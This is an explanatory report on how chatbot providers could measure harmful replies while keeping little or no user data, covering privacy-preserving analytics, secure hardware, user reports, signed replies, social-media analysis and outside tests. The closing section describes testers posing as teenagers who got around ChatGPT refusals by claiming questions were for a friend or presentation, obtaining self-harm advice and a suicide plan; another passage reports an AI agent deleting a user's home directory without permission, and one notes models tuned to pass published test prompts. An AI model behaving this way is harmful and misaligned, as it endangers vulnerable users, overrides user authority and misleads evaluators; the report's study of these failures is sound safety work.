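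In an accuracy test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final descriptions contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. An accuracy of 94% is enough to rank popular uses, but a 6% error rate would hide a harm that affects 0.15% of users.

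When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

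The researchers also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each group's average score with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

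All of this requires retained text. Clio can't group a conversation until it has others to compare it with, and Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements even from its safety runs. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single extreme case and can't prove that a pattern is absent.

### How an exact total can reveal one person

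Suppose an employer offers its 200 staff a counselling chatbot and publishes the number of current employees who have discussed suicide with it. Anna leaves, nobody else joins or leaves that day, and the number falls from four to three. Her former colleagues can now work out that she discussed suicide with the chatbot, though she told no one else. Requiring a minimum group size would not have prevented this, since both totals covered about 200 people.

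Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the result. It compares two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as Anna's. For every possible set of results E, the method must satisfy

Pr(result in E with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in E without it) + δ

The smaller the number ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit set by ε. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, Anna's record can make any published result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A colleague who thought there was a 1% chance she was in the count could raise that to at most about 2.7% after seeing the result, however much the colleague knew about everyone else.

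The guarantee weakens with each new release about the same people, because the values of ε add up. It also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one conversation and Anna had 20, a guarantee of ε = 1 per conversation becomes a weaker guarantee of ε = 20 for all her conversations together.

### Urania

Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy hard to apply to Clio because its output is free text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, found a way round this by making the published text depend only on noisy numbers. Their pipeline at Google Research has five steps:

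1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A noisy version of k-means chooses the group centres, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
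5. A model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step never receives a conversation, so it has no name or address to leak. The model in the fourth step does receive conversations, but each one can change at most five keyword counts by one each, and the noise is large enough to hide those changes. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if the models don't follow their instructions, whereas Clio relies on its models to identify private information.

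Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so they wrote a simplified Clio and compared Urania's output with it. The table below gives the share of the simplified Clio's topics that Urania also found. The total ε includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| The researchers' name for the setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics found |
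|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the four privacy settings to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the noisy grouping step, which places some centres so far from the data that no conversation joins them. They suspect that this step systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation but could not determine which. Such omissions would be a serious fault in a safety monitor, because a rare topic such as a new method of self-harm might be among the first left out.

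Even the "high privacy" setting gives a weak formal guarantee. With a total ε of 5, including one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely, so a 1% suspicion that the conversation was in the data could rise to about 60%. This is a worst case, and real leakage is probably far smaller. Google's researchers tried to work out from the output whether a particular conversation had been in the data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that applies Urania to people's use of image generators, reports that this attack revealed very little compared with the alternatives.

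Losing topics did not make the remaining descriptions worse. A language model comparing the two systems' summaries chose Urania's in 62 to 70% of cases. But when it scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so most comparisons were between two poor summaries.

Urania protects what a provider publishes, but the provider can still see the conversations because it needs all the text in one place to run the pipeline.

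### One million users and a rate of 0.15%

Counting yes-or-no answers is much easier than discovering topics. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) received a harmful reply this week. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that software on each user's phone determines without error whether its owner was one of them.

If the users trust nobody, each phone can randomise its own answer. At ε = 1, it gives the true answer with a probability of 73.1% and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" from Anna's phone then proves little, because 26.9% of phones whose owners had no harmful reply also answer "yes". The provider subtracts the false answers it expects:

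rate = (share answering yes − 0.2689) / 0.4621

This has the same form as the correction for classifier errors, since each phone behaves like a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 73.1%. If nobody had received a harmful reply, about 268,941 phones would still answer "yes". The 1,500 real cases raise the expected number by only 693, while chance typically shifts the actual number by about 444 in either direction. Dividing 444 by 462,100 gives a standard error of 0.096 percentage points.

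Alternatively, a system that everyone trusts could collect the true answers, get a total of 1,500 and add noise to it once. One person can change the total by at most one, so at ε = 1 the system draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1. This noise is between −3 and 3 95% of the time.

| | Each phone randomises its answer | A trusted system adds noise to the total |
|---|---|---|
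| Standard error of the rate | 0.096 percentage points | 0.00014 percentage points |
| Range of estimates in 95% of cases | −0.04% to 0.34% | 0.1497% to 0.1503% |
| Who handles the true answers | Only the user's own phone | The trusted system |

Both methods satisfy the definition at ε = 1. The provider can barely distinguish a rate of 0.15% from zero with the first method, and would need about 41 million users to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that rate. The second method loses negligible accuracy.

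The advantage is still large if the provider publishes a total every week. To keep ε at 1 for the whole year, it would have to use an ε of only 1/52 each week, which raises the scale of the noise from 1 to 52. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 74 people, or 5% of the weekly total of 1,500. If phones randomised their own answers instead, the standard error would be more than 5 percentage points, over 30 times the rate being measured.

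Counting harmful replies is harder than counting the users who receive them, because one person may receive hundreds. The system has to cap how much each person can add to the total and scale the noise to that cap. Raising the cap adds noise, but lowering it undercounts harmful replies to the people who receive the most of them, and those people may account for much of the harm in some services.

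In Google's system, software can set the cap automatically, aiming for the 83rd percentile of people's contributions. The software also needs to add noise when choosing the cap. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an attack on a user called Alice. The attacker mixes her record with 99 invented ones, arranged so that her record alone determines the 83rd percentile. An exact cap would then reveal whether she belonged to an embarrassing category.

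### Secure hardware as the trusted system

The accurate method needs something to handle the true answers of a million people. Users could trust the provider to do it, but a provider that promises not to read conversations is asking for trust in the very thing it has ruled out. Confidential computing lets a program do this work on the provider's server while the hardware keeps the provider out. The user's phone checks the program first, through a procedure called remote attestation:

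1. The server's processor creates a protected area and encrypts its memory. An administrator who inspects that memory finds only scrambled data.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads into the area. Changing the software changes the hash.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer, such as AMD or Intel, vouches for.
4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log of approved programs.
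5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the data so that only the program in the protected area can read it.

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. A program that copied every message to the provider could also pass the first three steps. Someone therefore has to read the published source code, build the program from it and confirm that its hash matches the one in the log.

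Cheu and colleagues' system adds a key service, which also runs in protected hardware. The phone attaches a policy to each upload, specifying which programs may process it, the values of ε and δ, and how many times it may contribute to a result. The key service releases the decryption key only to programs that match the policy. This lets a phone upload data on Monday for a program that doesn't start until Thursday.

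The key service also records how often the programs have used each upload. A dishonest operator might want to erase that record so they could repeat the same analysis until the noise averaged out, but the record is in the same database as the decryption keys, so erasing it would destroy the keys too.

An encrypted upload is still a stored copy. The key service erases each key after a set time, and the data then becomes permanently unreadable. Outsiders can't verify that this happens on schedule, because the operator supplies the clock. A provider that has promised to retain nothing would need its customers to accept this temporary copy.

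### Google's count of Recorder transcripts

Google first used this method to analyse AI use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that the app uploads some of the transcripts from people who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting. A small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, runs inside the protected hardware and assigns each transcript to a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The model handles one upload at a time, and the software resets it after each one so that nothing carries over. Google's analysts receive only the noisy count for each topic.

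Google can change the question it asks the model without weakening the guarantee, because the system adds the noise after the model answers. Even if an analyst asked whether a transcript mentioned Anna's full name and home town, the published count would not reveal her.

Lagzdin and Ramage propose having the model grade the quality of AI summaries, and checking whether a chatbot's reply encourages self-harm would need much the same system. Recorder is not a chatbot, and Google has not used it to publish a harm rate. But for a chatbot that runs on the user's phone, this approach may be the most promising way for its developer to measure harm in live use without seeing any conversations.

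The two descriptions of the system differ on what it protects. Lagzdin and Ramage say the guarantee of ε = 1 applies to each user, while Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as the protected record. The descriptions agree only if each person's data arrives in a single upload. Someone with ten uploads would have a guarantee of ε = 10. Cheu and colleagues plan to let analysts protect all of a user's uploads from a given week together.

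The system's capacity is also limited. Google's production workloads had up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch, according to slides from a June 2026 talk published by the computing association USENIX. The system still used ordinary processors and the same Gemma model, which has four billion parameters. Cheu and colleagues want to add graphics processors so that it can run models with more than 20 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at judging subtle harm, such as a reply that encourages an eating disorder in friendly language.

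Users no longer have to trust Google's staff with their transcripts, but they do have to trust the chip manufacturer, which the design assumes is independent of Google and does not collude with it. They also depend on an app from Google to check the key service properly. The hardware can also leak information through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted upload, the time a program takes or the order in which it reads memory. Cheu and colleagues do not claim to have solved this, and Lagzdin and Ramage make their guarantee subject to "known weaknesses" in the current hardware.

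Cryptography can reduce the dependence on a secure chip. Suppose a phone's answer is 1, meaning "yes". The phone picks a random number, say 734, and sends 734 to one server and −733 to another. Neither number reveals the answer by itself, but if each server adds up what it receives from every phone and the two totals are combined, the random parts cancel and the number of "yes" answers remains. If the two operators compare the numbers from individual phones, however, they can recover each phone's answer. The servers also only do addition, so the phone would have to run the classifier. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a design that combines cryptographic addition with secure hardware, so that users need to place less trust in any one party.

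### Safety checks in private inference services

The systems described so far analyse a copy of the text after the conversation. Private inference instead runs the chatbot's model in protected hardware, so the provider's usual classifiers can't read the text unless they run inside the same protected system.

Apple uses Private Cloud Compute for Siri requests sent to its servers, and Meta built Private Processing for AI tools in WhatsApp. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for phone features such as Magic Cue, which makes suggestions on the Pixel 10. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced a closed trial of Private Inference for business customers, the Russian outlet iXBT reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

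OpenAI has said the most about how safety checks would work with private inference. It plans to combine private inference with Private Safety Processing, which sends the company only an alert's category and severity. When the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the trial in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI had not disclosed Private Inference's technical design, customers or launch date, so it is unclear whether the safety check will run in the same protected area as the model.

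Google says its service makes data available to nobody but the user. InfoQ (2025) describes hardware that encrypts memory and isolates it from the host machine, and TechInformed reports that an outside auditor validated the initial design. These measures keep text inside the hardware, but they don't determine whether a classifier running there may send out a flag. This is also unclear for Apple's and Meta's services. The LessWrong essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* includes abuse monitoring among the things users of such services must still trust.

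A classifier inside the hardware could block a harmful reply without reporting it, but the provider would then learn nothing about the harm rate. It could add one to a noisy total, as in Google's Recorder system. Or it could send an alert about a particular account, which would let the provider act but also reveal something about that customer.

Outsiders need to know more about the classifier if it sends alerts than if it only contributes to totals. In Cheu and colleagues' design, the privacy guarantee comes from the noise, so it holds whatever question the model answers. A provider could keep its classifier's instructions secret, which makes them harder to evade, and still prove that the totals are private. Noise doesn't protect an alert about one account, so customers would need some way to check what the program can send to be sure that the provider receives only "severe, self-harm".

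### Errors and gaps in a private total

The noise in a well-designed count is tiny compared with the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier checks each of the million users once, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.997. It correctly flags 1,200 of the 1,500 people who received a harmful reply and wrongly flags about 2,996 others. The secure system then publishes a total that is usually within three of 4,196, even though the true number is 1,500. The total needs the usual correction for classifier errors.

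The provider also can't count a newly recognised harm in earlier uploads once the key service has erased their keys. Letting the model invent its own labels helps with unforeseen harms, but the system can release a new label only if enough people share it, because the label itself might identify someone. The USENIX slides give the example of a recording labelled "alien encounter", which the system withholds. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, a common rule sets the threshold at about 14 people, so the provider would probably not see the first few victims of a new harm.

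Combinations of categories are harder to count than single ones. According to *SHIP* (2026), which proposes an alternative to methods such as Urania, earlier work mostly releases a separate noisy total for each attribute. A provider could learn how many conversations were in Tamil and how many involved self-harm, but not how many Tamil conversations involved self-harm. The provider could therefore miss a classifier or chatbot that fails mainly in Tamil.

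Even the best of these methods are of little use to a small deployer. If a clinic's assistant gives three harmful replies in a month to three different patients, noise with a scale of 1 will move the total by two or more about one time in seven. The clinic could read a published figure of five as a serious decline, or one as an improvement, even if the true total had stayed at three. Pooling the totals of 100 clinics would make the noise unimportant, but would hide which clinic had the problem.

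A differentially private total also can't be used to find the people it counts. Software inside the protected hardware could add a crisis line's number to a suicidal user's chat without informing the provider. But asking a trained person to read the conversation, or calling an ambulance, requires the system to reveal which user is in danger, which differential privacy is designed to prevent.

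## Reports from users and people close to them

A privacy-protecting count of harmful replies does not show who received them or what they contained. A user who reports a reply can provide both, and may reveal a kind of failure the provider had not thought to look for.

Online services relied on user reports long before chatbots became popular. In 2022, Riana Pfefferkorn, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, a survey of companies that together served billions of people. More of the companies had a reporting feature than scanned content automatically. They strongly agreed that scanning was the most useful way to find child sexual abuse imagery, but considered it much less useful for other kinds of abuse. Software can match a known image by its hash, but only the recipient may know that a friendly-sounding message comes from a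 stalker.

Only the user can press the report button in a chatbot conversation, and that user may have asked for the harmful reply. On services where people message each other, the person reporting a message is often the one it was meant to hurt.

### From the button to a decision

A ChatGPT user can report a reply by tapping the thumbs-down icon under it, then "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI also accepts reports through a web form. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that feedback includes the entire conversation, and that the company may train its models on that conversation even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a Claude user taps thumbs up or down.

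Business and programming products have separate rules. Anthropic covers its commercial plans in *Is my data used for model training?* and its programming assistant, Claude Code, in *Data usage*. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes feedback from the Playground, a web page where developers try out models.

| How the user gives feedback | What the provider receives | How long it keeps the text |
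|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, thumbs down | The whole conversation | No period in the reporting instructions |
| Claude, consumer plans | The whole conversation | 5 years |
| Claude, business plans | The whole conversation | Up to 5 years |
| Claude Code, feedback command | The whole conversation, including code | 5 years |
| Claude Code, rating prompt | Only a rating, unless the user separately agrees to share the transcript | Up to 6 months if shared |
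| OpenAI Playground, if the customer has enabled feedback | The conversation up to that point, including files | No period in the instructions |

A reviewer often needs the earlier messages to judge a reply. But a father who reports a wrong medicine dose may also hand over everything he wrote about his child's illness, so some users will decide not to report. The rating prompt lets them show they are unhappy without sharing any text, but Anthropic then learns nothing about what went wrong.

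OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to read users' content when investigating abuse. To decide how to respond to a report, they first have to establish whether the problem came from the user or the model. Suspending an account may stop a fraudster, but if ChatGPT gave someone a wrong drug dose, the model or its filters need to change. If the dose came from an unreliable website, OpenAI's Model Quality team can apply a filter to keep ChatGPT from relying on that site again.

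For business plans, Anthropic separates feedback from the user's and customer's identifiers before using it. This protects the person who reported the reply, but staff reading the feedback may be unable to tell whether five similar complaints came from five people or one, or to contact a user who seems to be in danger. An organisation's owner can also switch off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

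### Reports when the provider keeps nothing

A user can't reopen a temporary ChatGPT conversation from their history after leaving it, unless they saved it. Someone who realises the next morning that a reply was dangerous may therefore be unable to show it to anyone, even though OpenAI may hold a copy for 30 days. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives the same default retention period for Claude's incognito chats. It is unclear whether tapping thumbs down in a temporary ChatGPT conversation makes OpenAI keep the text for longer.

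A user who deletes a ChatGPT conversation and then decides to report it can't get it back, even through OpenAI Support. OpenAI's *Report Content* form asks for web addresses where available. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* requires one, such as the full link to a conversation with its chatbot, Le Chat, so that staff can find the material.

Zero data retention (ZDR) largely closes the usual reporting channels. OpenAI doesn't let API customers with ZDR opt in to sharing feedback, and Anthropic never asks Claude Code users in ZDR organisations to share a transcript after they give a rating. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company also disables Claude Code features that need to store prompts or replies. But Claude Code saves transcripts on the user's computer for 30 days by default, so the user may have the full text of a reply that Anthropic has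 deleted.

For most other products, the report has to go to the deployer. Anthropic rejects requests sent from a web browser by organisations with zero data retention, so a clinic with this arrangement has to pass every message to and from its web assistant through its own server. The clinic can add a report button and keep the replies that patients complain about. It can then correct the assistant's hidden instructions or send the text to the provider. If nobody at the clinic reads the complaints, the provider will never learn of them.

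When someone sends the provider a copy of a chatbot's reply, the provider has to decide whether to trust it, because anyone can edit the reply's text in a browser and take a screenshot.

### Message franking

Encrypted messaging services were the first to need a way to verify reported messages, because they can't read the messages they deliver. Facebook's solution, message franking, is named after the stamp a post office puts on a letter. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short tag. Changing one character of the message changes the tag, and nobody can work out the correct tag without the key.

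Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) describes the procedure. Suppose Bob sends Alice a threat:

1. Bob's phone picks a random number N, adds it to the message to form M, and computes a tag, T = HMAC(N, M).
2. The phone encrypts M, with N inside it, and sends the result to Facebook along with T. Facebook can't work out the message from T.
3. Facebook uses its own secret key K to compute a second tag, R = HMAC(K, T and context). The context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. Facebook then forwards the encrypted message and both tags to Alice.
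4. Alice's phone decrypts the message, finds N and checks T. If T is wrong, the phone discards the message without showing it. Bob therefore can't send her a threat with a false tag that would make her report fail.
5. If Alice reports the threat, her phone sends Facebook the message, N, R and the context. Facebook recomputes T and then R. If R matches, the message is the one Bob sent.

Facebook needs to keep only its key K, not a copy of the message. An outsider who obtains the conversation can't use the tags to prove it is genuine, because only Facebook has K. Facebook intended this, so that people could still deny having written a leaked private message.

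Franking also has to work with messages that disappear from the screen after a set time. Facebook's app hides these messages on schedule but keeps the text on the phone a little longer so that the recipient can still report them. A chatbot app could do the same for its users while the provider deleted its own copy at once.

Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Message Franking*, broke the version of message franking that Facebook used for images and videos. A malicious user could send an offensive image in a way that made the recipient's report fail. The attack worked because Facebook, for speed, had used an encryption method that does not tie each encrypted file to a single possible image.

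Even a genuine message can mislead if the person reporting it leaves out what came before. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) gives an example in which Bob appears to mock Alice's loss only because she has omitted the earlier message he was answering. Namavari and Ristenpart propose that the service count the messages each person sends and receives, and include the counts in its tags. Someone can still report only part of a conversation, but the moderator can see how many messages are missing and in what order the others arrived.

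### Signing a chatbot's replies

A chatbot provider has an easier task because it generates the reply itself and has the text at the moment of delivery. It can skip Bob's part of the procedure and compute a single tag:

tag = HMAC(K, conversation number, turn number, hash of the prompt, hash of the reply, model version, time)

The provider sends the tag with the reply, deletes the text and keeps the key. The user's app stores the conversation and the tags. Suppose the model told the father to give 225 milligrams of paracetamol, and someone changes the figure to 2,250 before reporting it. The altered reply will have a different hash, so the tag won't match. If the model did write 2,250, the provider can confirm it months later without having stored the conversation. With private inference, a program inside the protected hardware could compute the tag.

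Only the provider can check an HMAC tag, which is a problem if the complaint is about the provider. A public-key signature would let a court, regulator or journalist check that the reply is genuine. But it would also let a blackmailer prove that a stolen conversation about someone's affair or illness was genuine.

A valid tag doesn't show that the model behaved badly. A user could report an insulting reply and leave out their earlier request for a comedy sketch. If turns were numbered, as in Namavari and Ristenpart's design, the provider could see that messages were missing and ask for them. The deployer's hidden instructions are harder to obtain because the user never had them. The provider could include a separate hash of those instructions in the tag so the deployer could show which instructions it had used. A user could also generate 50 answers and report the worst, so a signed reply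 shows only that the failure happened at least once.

No major chatbot provider appears to use signed replies to authenticate abuse reports. The published reporting procedures rely on the provider's own copy of the reply or a link to that copy. Signing would add very little computation, but apps would have to keep the signatures, and screenshots or copied text would not include them.

### Why reports give no harm rate

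The number of reports depends on much more than the number of harmful replies:

reports = harmful replies × chance of noticing × chance of reporting + mistaken reports

The chance of reporting here applies to people who have noticed the harm. Suppose a newspaper covers a death linked to a chatbot, and the provider responds by improving the model and moving the report button to a more visible place. The following figures are invented:

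| | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance that the user notices | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that a user who notices reports it | 5% | 10% |
| Correct reports | 50 | 90 |
| Mistaken reports | 30 | 60 |
| All reports | 80 | 150 |

Harmful replies fall by 40%, while reports rise by 88%. Reports can also fall while a model gets worse, for example if the provider hides the report button in a menu.

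The provider could read the reports and remove the mistaken ones, but it couldn't calculate the number of harmful replies without knowing what share of them users report. If it had 50 correct reports in the first month, it would estimate 5,000 harmful replies at a reporting rate of 1%, 2,500 at 2%, and 10,000 at 0.5%.

A provider with full logs could estimate the percentage of harmful replies that users report by finding harmful replies in a random sample and checking how many had been reported. If users had reported two of 200, the estimate would be 1%, but anything from about 0.1% to 3.6% would be plausible. The number of harmful replies in the first month could then be from about 1,400 to 41,000. A provider that deletes the text can't draw this sample.

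Reports are more useful for checking a classifier. Suppose staff confirm 50 reports, and the stored safety signals show that the classifier had flagged 40 of those replies. Its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a plausible range of 66 to 90%. Under ZDR, this would work only if each report included a request number that the provider could match with a signal. The estimate would probably be too high, since users tend to notice the same blatant replies that classifiers catch. The ten unflagged replies may be the most valuable finding, because the provider might not otherwise have known about them.

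### Users who will not report

The chance that a user will report a harmful reply is close to zero if the user wanted it. Someone who asked how to stalk a former partner has no reason to complain when the chatbot explains how, and a person with an eating disorder may be grateful for advice on hiding weight loss. An increase in such replies will therefore not produce more reports.

People who believe a false answer don't notice the error. They may find out later, when a child becomes ill or the tax office sends a penalty, but by then a copy kept for 30 days may have been deleted. Ranking problems by the number of complaints can therefore distort a provider's priorities. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 insulting replies and 1,000 wrong doses. If users notice 90% of the insults and 2% of the wrong doses, and report a tenth of what they notice, the provider receives 90 reports about insults and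 two about doses.

Children may not realise that a sexual or manipulative reply is inappropriate. Those who do may keep quiet because they expect a parent to take away the phone. A menu item called "Safety or Legal concern" also means little to a nine-year-old. A suicidal adult may be too distressed to fill in a form, or may see the chatbot as the only one who understands them and want to protect it.

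### Relatives, parental alerts and trusted contacts

A relative may notice a problem that the user can't see or won't report. Relatives normally can't access the user's account, so they first need a copy of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared conversation without signing in. But the user normally has to create the link, and a user who is hiding the conversation won't do that.

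Relatives may also find a conversation long after it took place. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned five months after her death that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. If she had used temporary chats, the copies OpenAI keeps for 30 days for safety purposes would normally have been deleted by then, and her parents would have had no conversation to read or report.

Parental alerts go in the opposite direction, from the service to the family. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's. If its systems detected possible self-harm, trained staff would review the case and could notify the parents, without giving them general access to the conversations. For adults, the equivalent is a trusted contact, whom the user chooses in advance and the service may alert. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring an opt-in feature of this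 kind.

Alerts to parents could save a life, but they add little independent evidence about how often harm occurs, because parents hear only about cases the classifier has already detected. The absence of an alert therefore doesn't show that a child is safe. After a mistaken alert, a teenager may stop using the chatbot or switch to one without controls. An alert can also put a child at risk if they were asking the chatbot for help with the parent who receives it.

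A provider that supplies a model to another company's companion app usually doesn't know who the user's parents or friends are. The app's company would have to collect those contacts and send the alerts, and it would need its own classifier or quick access to the provider's flags.

### Complaints on social media

People who never use a report button sometimes describe their experience publicly. These descriptions remain available after the original conversation is deleted, and outsiders can collect them without the provider's permission. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. Most of the researchers work at Google.

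They used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to pick out posts about harm from AI, which left about 575,000. The model summarised each post and extracted short descriptions of the problem, such as "API token leaks". It then merged similar descriptions, arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned each post to one or more of them. Because the categories came from the posts rather than from experts, they included harms that expert lists tend to leave out, such as grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion.

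User frustration was the largest category, at 45% of posts, followed by false or inaccurate output (16%) and psychological distress (14%). Many of the frustration posts were routine product complaints. Posts about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026. In one, a user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.

About 8,500 posts described grief over a lost companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues could see the effect of such changes within days, much sooner than in incident databases that depend on press coverage. A company that deletes every conversation could use the same method to learn that an update had upset its users.

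The filter's accuracy is less certain than it appears from the published figures. The researchers checked 50 posts the filter had selected and 50 it had rejected. They reported a precision of 0.70, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts may not be about AI harm, although the researchers expected later sorting to remove some of these. They also reported a sensitivity of 0.97, which corresponds to one missed post among the 50 rejected ones, but that figure applies to the evenly divided sample. If 2% of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts were also misses, the filter would have overlooked about 100,000 relevant posts, and its sensitivity would be nearer 0.80. This estimate is very rough because it is based on one missed post, but 0.97 is probably too high for the full collection.

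The posts also can't be used to count incidents, because some describe fear of a future harm and nobody checked the accounts against a transcript. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The analysis left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, and the researchers did not systematically test the model in languages other than English. One user, who had treated a chatbot as a therapist and then deleted the account, was terrified that the conversations would leak. People with that fear may be unwilling to discuss publicly what the chatbot told them or to report it to the company.

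Rowe and colleagues found that posts about AI harm increased throughout the 18 months, which they interpret as a sign of wider use and of more harm. Their choice of communities may have exaggerated the increase. They selected the 1,000 communities with the highest share of such posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. A community that began discussing AI problems in 2026 could be included, while one that had discussed them heavily in early 2025 and then stopped could be left out. The total would then appear to rise even if complaints across Reddit had stayed level. This selection effect is less likely to explain the sudden peaks in grief, which coincided with particular changes to the models.

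## Tests, donated transcripts and incident records gathered by outsiders

People who complain about a chatbot on social media rarely publish the conversation. Outsiders who want the text have to generate replies themselves, ask users for their copies or collect conversations that users have made public. They can also count news reports, which tend to cover the most serious cases. If a provider deletes its copies of replies, researchers can still test the product, but users may have nothing to donate.

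### Testers posing as teenagers

In a simulated-user test, researchers or software pose as users and record the replies, so the testers have a copy even if the provider keeps none.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested ChatGPT for its report *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025). Its researchers opened three accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the United States. "Bridget" was depressed and suicidal, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" was interested in alcohol and drugs. The researchers sent 20 prompts from each account in a conversation of up to two hours. ChatGPT gave Bridget advice on injuring herself within two minutes and wrote her a suicide plan within 65 minutes. The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

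The 53% is an average over prompts with very different results. According to the full report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), 36 of the 60 prompts produced all 638 harmful replies through the API. About 89% of the replies to those 36 were harmful, while the other 24 produced no harmful replies in 20 attempts each. The result depends heavily on which prompts the researchers wrote. If they had replaced ten typical prompts from the 36 with ten that never produced a harmful reply, the share would have dropped from 53% to about 38%.

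The 1,200 replies also give a less precise estimate than 1,200 independent replies would, because they came from only 60 prompts, each repeated 20 times. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if all the replies were independent, but it is at least 11 points if the 60 prompts are treated as the sample. Even the 11-point figure assumes that the prompts were drawn at random from the questions vulnerable teenagers ask, whereas the researchers wrote them, drawing on earlier research and self-harm forums. The prompts ranged from requests for suicide methods to a question about whether steroids make people taller.

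The researchers labelled a reply harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it included a warning. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky activity but then gave detailed plans, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The figure would have been lower if replies with a clear warning had not been counted as harmful.

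The chat interface did worse than the API. There, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply, although the researchers had given the API 20 chances to fail on each prompt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that ChatGPT's hidden instructions may make it more compliant. The testers' persistence could also explain the gap, because when ChatGPT refused in the interface, they told it the question was for a friend or a presentation, and it often answered. The 53% figure comes only from the API, so it doesn't measure how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

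Turning the result into a harm rate would also require knowing the share of conversations in which real users ask such questions. If such prompts appeared in 0.1% of conversations, a 53% chance of failure would mean harmful replies in about 0.05% of all conversations. If they appeared in 1%, the rate would be ten times higher. The test estimates the chance of failure only for the wording the researchers used.

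A test like this is better suited to comparing models. The centre tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. It published its 60 prompts, so anyone could send them to the model's successors. But a developer could improve a model's answers to those prompts without making it safer on similar ones. Testers could guard against this by writing new prompts on the same themes and keeping them private.

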